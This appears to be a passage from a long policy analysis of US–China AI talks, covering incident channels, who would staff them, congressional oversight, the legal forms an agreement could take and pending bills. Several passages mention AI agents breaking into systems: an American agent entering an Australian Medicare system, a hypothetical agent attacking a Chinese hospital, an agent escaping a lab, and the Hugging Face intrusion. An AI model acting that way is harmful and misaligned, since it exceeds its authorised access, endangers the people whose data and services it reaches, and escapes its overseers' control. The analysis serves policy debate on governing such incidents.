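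The other weakness is timing, since the leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham himself said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit this December, which would give the US and China something to react to almost a year earlier.

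| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly assessments | Voted against its members | Voted for them |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion | Critical | Supports it |
| WAICO | 29 founders and later signers | Cooperation and training | Outside | Founder and host |
| G20, Manchester Compact | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Principles for each country to apply | Rejects global regulation | Prefers the UN |
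| US-led declarations | Countries that Washington invites | Statements of shared policy | Leader | Objects to "exclusive" circles |

### Two powers first, or everyone at once?

After the September summit, a reporter in Beijing told Guo that the two-country mechanism looked closer to the American model, and asked whether China had changed its position and whether such a mechanism was enough for global governance. Guo's reply, reported with the question in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), called the dialogue an important pathway for developing AI for good and said the UN should remain the main channel, but did not address whether the dialogue was enough.

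In June, Mao said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major powers, according to Global Times' *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026). Four months later, Wang proposed that two major powers, China and the US, discuss rules for the whole world, which is in tension with Mao's statement. A government in Jakarta or Brasília that joined WAICO to gain a say in those rules could reasonably ask why Washington should help draft them.

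The best precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries then bargained for changes, including stronger guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined, and they would have been very unlikely to do so without a prior agreement between the superpowers. But many have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the deal. China thought the treaty unfair and stayed out until 1992. Its demand that restraint on AI come with access to the technology closely resembles the bargain the non-nuclear states made.

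Whether a US–China agreement has to come before wider rules depends on the subject. Nobody can limit the training of frontier models unless Washington and Beijing agree, and they first have to agree on how to verify a limit. Other governments can set definitions and reporting duties without them. The European Union already has deadlines for reporting incidents that apply to developers that signed its code of practice, and other governments can require reports from companies that want to sell in their markets. If these governments wait for the two powers, they may wait a long time and have no say in the terms.

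### Would Beijing control the standards?

The American worry about standards has some basis. Under the 2025 action plan, countries would develop AI standards through international bodies, with industry playing a large role, and would work towards a single set of standards for computing power. Governments vote in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, while national standards organisations vote in the other two bodies the plan names. Company engineers write most of the drafts. A country that trains foreign officials, gives away models and sends many engineers to meetings will gain influence in all three bodies without breaking any rules.

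Values could enter the talks the same way. China's 2023 initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social order". A democracy might support that as a defence against foreign propaganda, but a government that censors its citizens could cite it to justify blocking foreign models. When the Security Council first discussed AI, in 2023, the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

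Still, refusing to take part does not reduce this influence. If American delegates are absent, Chinese delegates will meet less resistance, and the February vote suggests that few countries will join Washington in staying away. If the Americans attend, deciding by consensus, which China itself recommends, would give them a veto. They would also not be alone in insisting on national control. At the Security Council in September, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls over AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia is a founder of WAICO, so even Beijing's partners may not want a strong global regulator.

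The better American objection is to WAICO itself, because China started it, hosts it and will probably pay for much of it. Washington can decline to join WAICO and still send scientists to a UN panel with members from many countries.

### Incidents that pass through third countries

Even an incident channel between the two governments, which looks like the easiest part of the talks for Washington to keep out of the global governance debate, may be drawn into it. In the Medicare breach, an American AI agent broke into an Australian government system, and Australia would not have been part of a US–China channel.

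If officials applied Bessent's November wording to a more serious version of the Australian case, Washington would have to tell Beijing that an agent had found a way into an American ally's health portal, perhaps before the Australians had fixed the flaw. No American official is likely to do that. Beijing would be just as reluctant to tell Washington that a Chinese agent was inside a ministry in Vietnam.

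The two governments could leave such cases out and limit the channel to incidents in which an American or Chinese system harms the other country. But even those incidents can involve a third country. Suppose an agent under test in California attacks a Chinese hospital through rented servers in Singapore. The Singaporean authorities would hold the records showing where the attack came from, but might learn of it only when American or Chinese investigators asked for those records. They would also want to know whether the agent had damaged anything in Singapore.

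One rule would deal with most of this. Whoever learns of an incident should first tell the country whose systems are in danger, and use the US–China channel only if the event could also cause a misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing. The 1986 nuclear accident convention works roughly this way, but AI has no equivalent of the agency that passes on the notices. Until one exists, national cybersecurity agencies could pass them on, since they already exchange warnings across borders. Countries would not need to settle the argument over global governance first.

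The definition of an incident is harder to keep separate. If Washington and Beijing agree on one, it will be the first that both leading AI powers accept, and Burnham's officials, the UN panel and regulators elsewhere will have good reason to copy it. Other countries would then have a threshold designed to prevent war between the US and China, which could easily be too high for their own needs. A quiet theft of medical records, for example, would not bring the two powers close to war, but it would matter a great deal to the country whose patients' records were stolen.

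## Who would run the talks and who would answer for them

An incident channel needs people who can answer at any hour, shared rules need negotiators and inspectors, and global governance needs delegates and a budget. Neither government has an agency that can provide all of these. Asia Society found an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where most officials with power cannot test a frontier model and the people who can have little power. For now, both governments have assigned the talks to trade officials.

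### The trade negotiators

Bessent leads for Washington because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had already assigned to him. He has regular contact with the Chinese side and direct access to the president. But the Treasury has traditionally had little involvement in AI, and Asia Society expected his small staff to be stretched by the many agencies that want to take part. Most of the government's model testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Bessent had spoken openly about his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over AI chips, though in November he played them down, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

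In May, Beijing had not named a counterpart, although Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had joined the preliminary discussions, according to AESOP Academy (2026). By September, Bessent was meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, whose portfolio covers finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. Other leaders oversee the agencies that deal most directly with AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the Cyberspace Administration of China, which clears generative AI services for public use. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology, and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. Cai and Ding outrank He Lifeng, who can pass on an American request but cannot order their agencies to meet it.

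The two negotiators have even less authority over the November understanding on military AI. Bessent announced it, but the Pentagon would have to apply it. In May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called guardrail conversations productive and added that it was "also our job to run the fastest", Mitchell reported in *Hegseth*. In China, the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The two presidents would have to set any serious rule on military AI, and defence officials would then have to agree on what it means.

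Still, putting trade officials in charge gives the AI talks a regular occasion, because tariffs force those officials to meet. The 2024 Geneva talks had no such support and did not survive the change of administration in Washington. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could end too, and the tariff truce expires in January.

The Foreign Ministry chaired the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks, but it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the agencies that regulate AI. Some of those agencies also sent officials, so the R Street Institute's complaint that Beijing sent diplomats instead of engineers is only partly fair. Asia Society found that both sides had too little technical capacity.

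At about the same time, American and Chinese technical experts with close government ties met unofficially in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Such experts could join the official delegations. Asia Society suggests watching whether Beijing includes Zeng Yi, a safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Replacing diplomats with finance officials does not by itself add technical expertise.

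### Who would staff an incident channel

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Type of host | United States | China | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Defense Department | Defence ministry | A telephone link already exists | China has often refused to use it |
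| Diplomatic | State Department | Foreign Ministry | Officials can speak for their governments | Little technical knowledge |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Cyberspace Administration | Experience with intrusions | Less experience with how models behave |
| Technical | CAISI | A network of research institutes | Understanding of models | No authority to commit a government |
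| Economic | Treasury | Vice premier's office | Access to the leaders | Neither is an emergency service |

The channel would have to be staffed day and night, because noon in Beijing is around midnight in Washington and an intrusion that looks like an attack could not wait until morning, though most incidents could. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people once holidays and illness are counted. Adding an engineer to every shift would double that number.

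CAISI would be the obvious place to find the American engineers, since it has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. But it can only make recommendations, and a Chinese official calling at night would want someone who could speak for Washington. Its political position is also weak. In April, the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new executive order. Lutnick created the centre himself, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

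The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center would probably be better placed to run the American end. Its duty officers already work around the clock, though it would need CAISI engineers on call and a line to Beijing.

On the Chinese side, the Cyberspace Administration is the strongest candidate to run the talks. It works with the national computer emergency team, and Asia Society expects its warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly. It is also China's internet censor, so some members of Congress would object to any regular contact with it. The Foreign Ministry would be easier to accept, but it would have to get answers from other agencies, which would delay its replies to the Americans.

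### Negotiating and inspecting shared rules

To compare testing practices, both sides would need to bring their testers to the talks, and the American testers are spread across several agencies. Under the June executive order, national security agencies lead the testing of advanced models for cyber capabilities, with help from CAISI. Developers can choose to give these agencies access to a model up to 30 days before release. The test is classified, so American officials could not offer it to China as a common standard.

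Asia Society thinks biological, chemical and nuclear dangers might be an easier place to start, because neither government wants third parties to learn how to make such weapons. The US Energy Department has relevant experience. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency has tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone with nuclear or radiological weapons. But it did so in a top-secret setting, which limits what the Americans who know most about such tests can say.

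China has no equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in 2025, is a network that does no testing itself, though some members do, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner. Chinese researchers also argue that properly assessing a model's safety requires access to it, which officials in Washington can easily interpret as a request for American technology.

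Inspectors would be harder to find than negotiators. For the 1987 missile treaty, Washington created an agency within the Defense Department to carry out inspections and escort Soviet inspectors. No agency has that job for data centres. The Commerce Department's export-control officials probably know most about where American chips are, but Beijing sees them as the people denying it those chips. A joint technical body could do this work, but each government would first have to train staff for it.

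### Delegates and money for global governance

Officials other than Bessent and He Lifeng represent the two countries in global forums. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China at the United Nations, and a vice minister of science represented China at the Paris AI summit in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States at the Security Council in September, where he rejected global controls. If Bessent and He wanted other countries to adopt something they had agreed on, they would have to hand it to colleagues who have not taken part in their talks and, on the American side, may oppose it.

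Member states pay for the UN's regular budget according to a scale based mainly on national income. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 percent and China 20 percent, up from about 1 percent in 2000. Congress has to approve the American payment, and the United States has often paid late or withheld part of it. A body that inspected data centres would cost far more than a panel that writes reports, and Congress would have to fund it every year.

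The G20 has no permanent staff, and the host country organises its meetings, so the United States could join Britain's proposed Manchester Compact without paying into a new organisation.

### The companies that own the systems

Whatever the scope of the talks, the two governments depend on companies for facts. Asia Society notes that the people who best understand frontier models work in small teams at the leading laboratories.

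In November, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, vice chair of Trump's AI task force, reviewed progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Task force members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. The administration has not announced a compulsory reporting system, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

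Companies could also send engineers to the talks. An engineer from a laboratory where an AI agent had escaped could explain the failure better than any official, but the engineer's employer would have reasons to play it down, avoid lawsuits and keep its methods from competitors. Officials could limit this conflict of interest by calling in company staff only to answer questions about a particular incident and making the decisions themselves.

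Chipmakers have been the most visible companies at the summits. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was present in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. He and Lisa Su of AMD sat at the head table at the September state dinner. Days later, their companies were urging the administration to get chip restrictions removed from the defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Neither executive is known to have had a formal role in the AI dialogue, and their interest in sales to China is a good reason to keep them out of safety talks, which Chinese officials might try to link to chips.

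Under international law, a government is not usually responsible for what a private company does on its own initiative. But if an American company's AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would expect Washington to stop it and explain what happened. Washington has limited powers to do so. The Commerce Department has used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so the administration can restrict a model without a new law. But laboratories' agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and no federal law gives officials a general right to see a laboratory's test records.

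Chinese officials have more control over what reaches the public, because developers must register generative AI services and pass security assessments. But officials may not know what happens inside a laboratory. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI does with American ones.

### What legal form an agreement could take

The president can talk to Beijing about any subject without asking Congress. Congress matters more when he wants to make a binding commitment, spend money or impose obligations on companies.

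| Legal form | What Congress does | Earlier example | AI subject it could suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding text | Receives it in some cases | The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Exchange of testing practice |
| Executive agreement | Receives the text | The 1963 hotline memorandum | Incident channel |
| Agreement approved by law | Passes it by majority in both chambers | The 1972 interim agreement on missiles | Common release rules |
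| Treaty | Needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | New START, 2010 | Pause or limits on training |

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to send Congress the international agreements it makes without the Senate's consent. Presidents could avoid this by calling a text non-binding, until Congress widened the law in a 2022 defence bill. Since September 2023, the secretary of state has also had to report monthly on non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can also require the secretary to report a non-binding instrument by asking in writing.

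Gregory Meeks, who led the House Democrats' letter on AI talks, has this power as the senior Democrat on one of those committees. He could use it to ask for the terms of the November understanding on military AI, but he might receive very little if officials never wrote them down. The law also exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so a memorandum on the incident channel would probably reach Congress if the State Department or the Treasury signed it, but might not if the Pentagon did.

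Limits on AI development would raise a harder, unsettled legal question about whether a frontier model counts as an armament. If it does, Trump could not agree to a pause on his own, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the president from committing the country to reduce or limit its armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or new legislation. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, and no Republican signed the senators' September letter asking for an agreement.

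Even with a treaty, Congress would normally have to pass a law before officials could fine a company for breaking it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but the party leadership controls the outcome.

### Bans on spending

Congress can also forbid agencies to spend money on talks. The best-known example is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has used repeatedly since 2011 to bar NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. The ban does not apply if the agency certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

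The ban does not cover the Treasury, the State Department or CAISI, so it does not stop the present dialogue, but it would affect Kratsios, whose office it names. In 2011, his predecessor John Holdren met Chinese officials during a wider government dialogue despite the ban. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that Holdren's office had illegally spent about $3,500. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use a spending ban to control whom the president sends to conduct diplomacy. A ban on AI talks would probably lead to the same dispute, though a president could sometimes avoid it by sending someone from another agency.

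Other proposals would restrict the experts. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to bar Americans from developing AI with Chinese partners, which might also have prevented joint work on safety. The House later added to its defence bill a measure from John Moolenaar that would have denied federal research money to scientists who work with institutions controlled by a foreign adversary. Negotiators left the measure out of the final law. A university scientist advising an American delegation would have had to consider such a rule before starting a project with a Chinese colleague.

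### Bills that would require or fund talks

A bill from Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California contains the most direct instruction to negotiate. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* reports that the bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to seek binding, verifiable safeguards with China. The talks would cover testing, independent audits, incident reporting and ways to check compliance, and the two countries would set up a hotline. Liccardo hoped that agreeing on red lines now could avoid the need for emergency calls later.

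Under the bill, the State Department would lead the negotiations, and CAISI would get $100 million, about ten times its current annual budget, to bring experts together on common tests. The bill would remove legal barriers to narrowly defined talks between American and Chinese safety experts, but would forbid participants from sharing trade secrets, sensitive security information or anything that would help distillation. The State and Commerce Departments would have to report to Congress every month.

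This is a sensible answer to the fear of leaks, but a president could treat an order to negotiate as advice, because courts have long accepted that the president alone speaks for the country in negotiations. Congress has more control over the money, and a larger CAISI would be useful even if Beijing refused to talk.

Bills regulating companies could matter just as much to the channel. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the largest commercial systems to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a company to slow down or shut off a system. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points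 out that the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model. The law might therefore not cover a similar incident.

Another bipartisan bill would write CAISI into law and have developers report accidents to it. If Congress passed both bills, the US side of the channel would have to collect reports from two departments. A third proposal, the American Leadership in AI Act, would also give CAISI a legal basis, but with only $10 million, according to ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation.

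Congress is closer to acting on chips. In early December, negotiators cleared three measures for the final defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The original version of one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Trump could veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale.

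### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Meeks is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Maria Cantwell, who signed the senators' letter, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Lieu will join the House leadership as caucus chair. Legislators who want more than an incident channel will then decide which bills get hearings.

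Committee chairs can summon officials and question them in public. Senators questioned Huang in early December at a televised hearing on Nvidia's compliance with export controls. They could ask Bessent what counts as a serious incident, who will answer the line and whether the military understanding is in writing. He may decline to discuss an ongoing negotiation, but a public question would make it harder to leave the channel with no one responsible for it. However, the finance and banking committees do most of the oversight of the Treasury, so the committees that know most about diplomacy or AI may have to compete for his time.

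The new majorities cannot force Trump to accept shared rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and he can veto those that pass. Democrats are divided on how to organise the work. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, while Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint panel of both chambers. Kasanmascheff reported that some incoming committee chairs worry another panel would complicate bills they have already begun.

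A Democratic Congress will not make it easier to offer Beijing chips in return for safety commitments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, and Democrats including Schumer have pressed for tighter controls. Analysts consulted for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new politics in Washington to test the truce with China. Bessent may soon face committees that want more from the AI talks but leave him less to offer in return.
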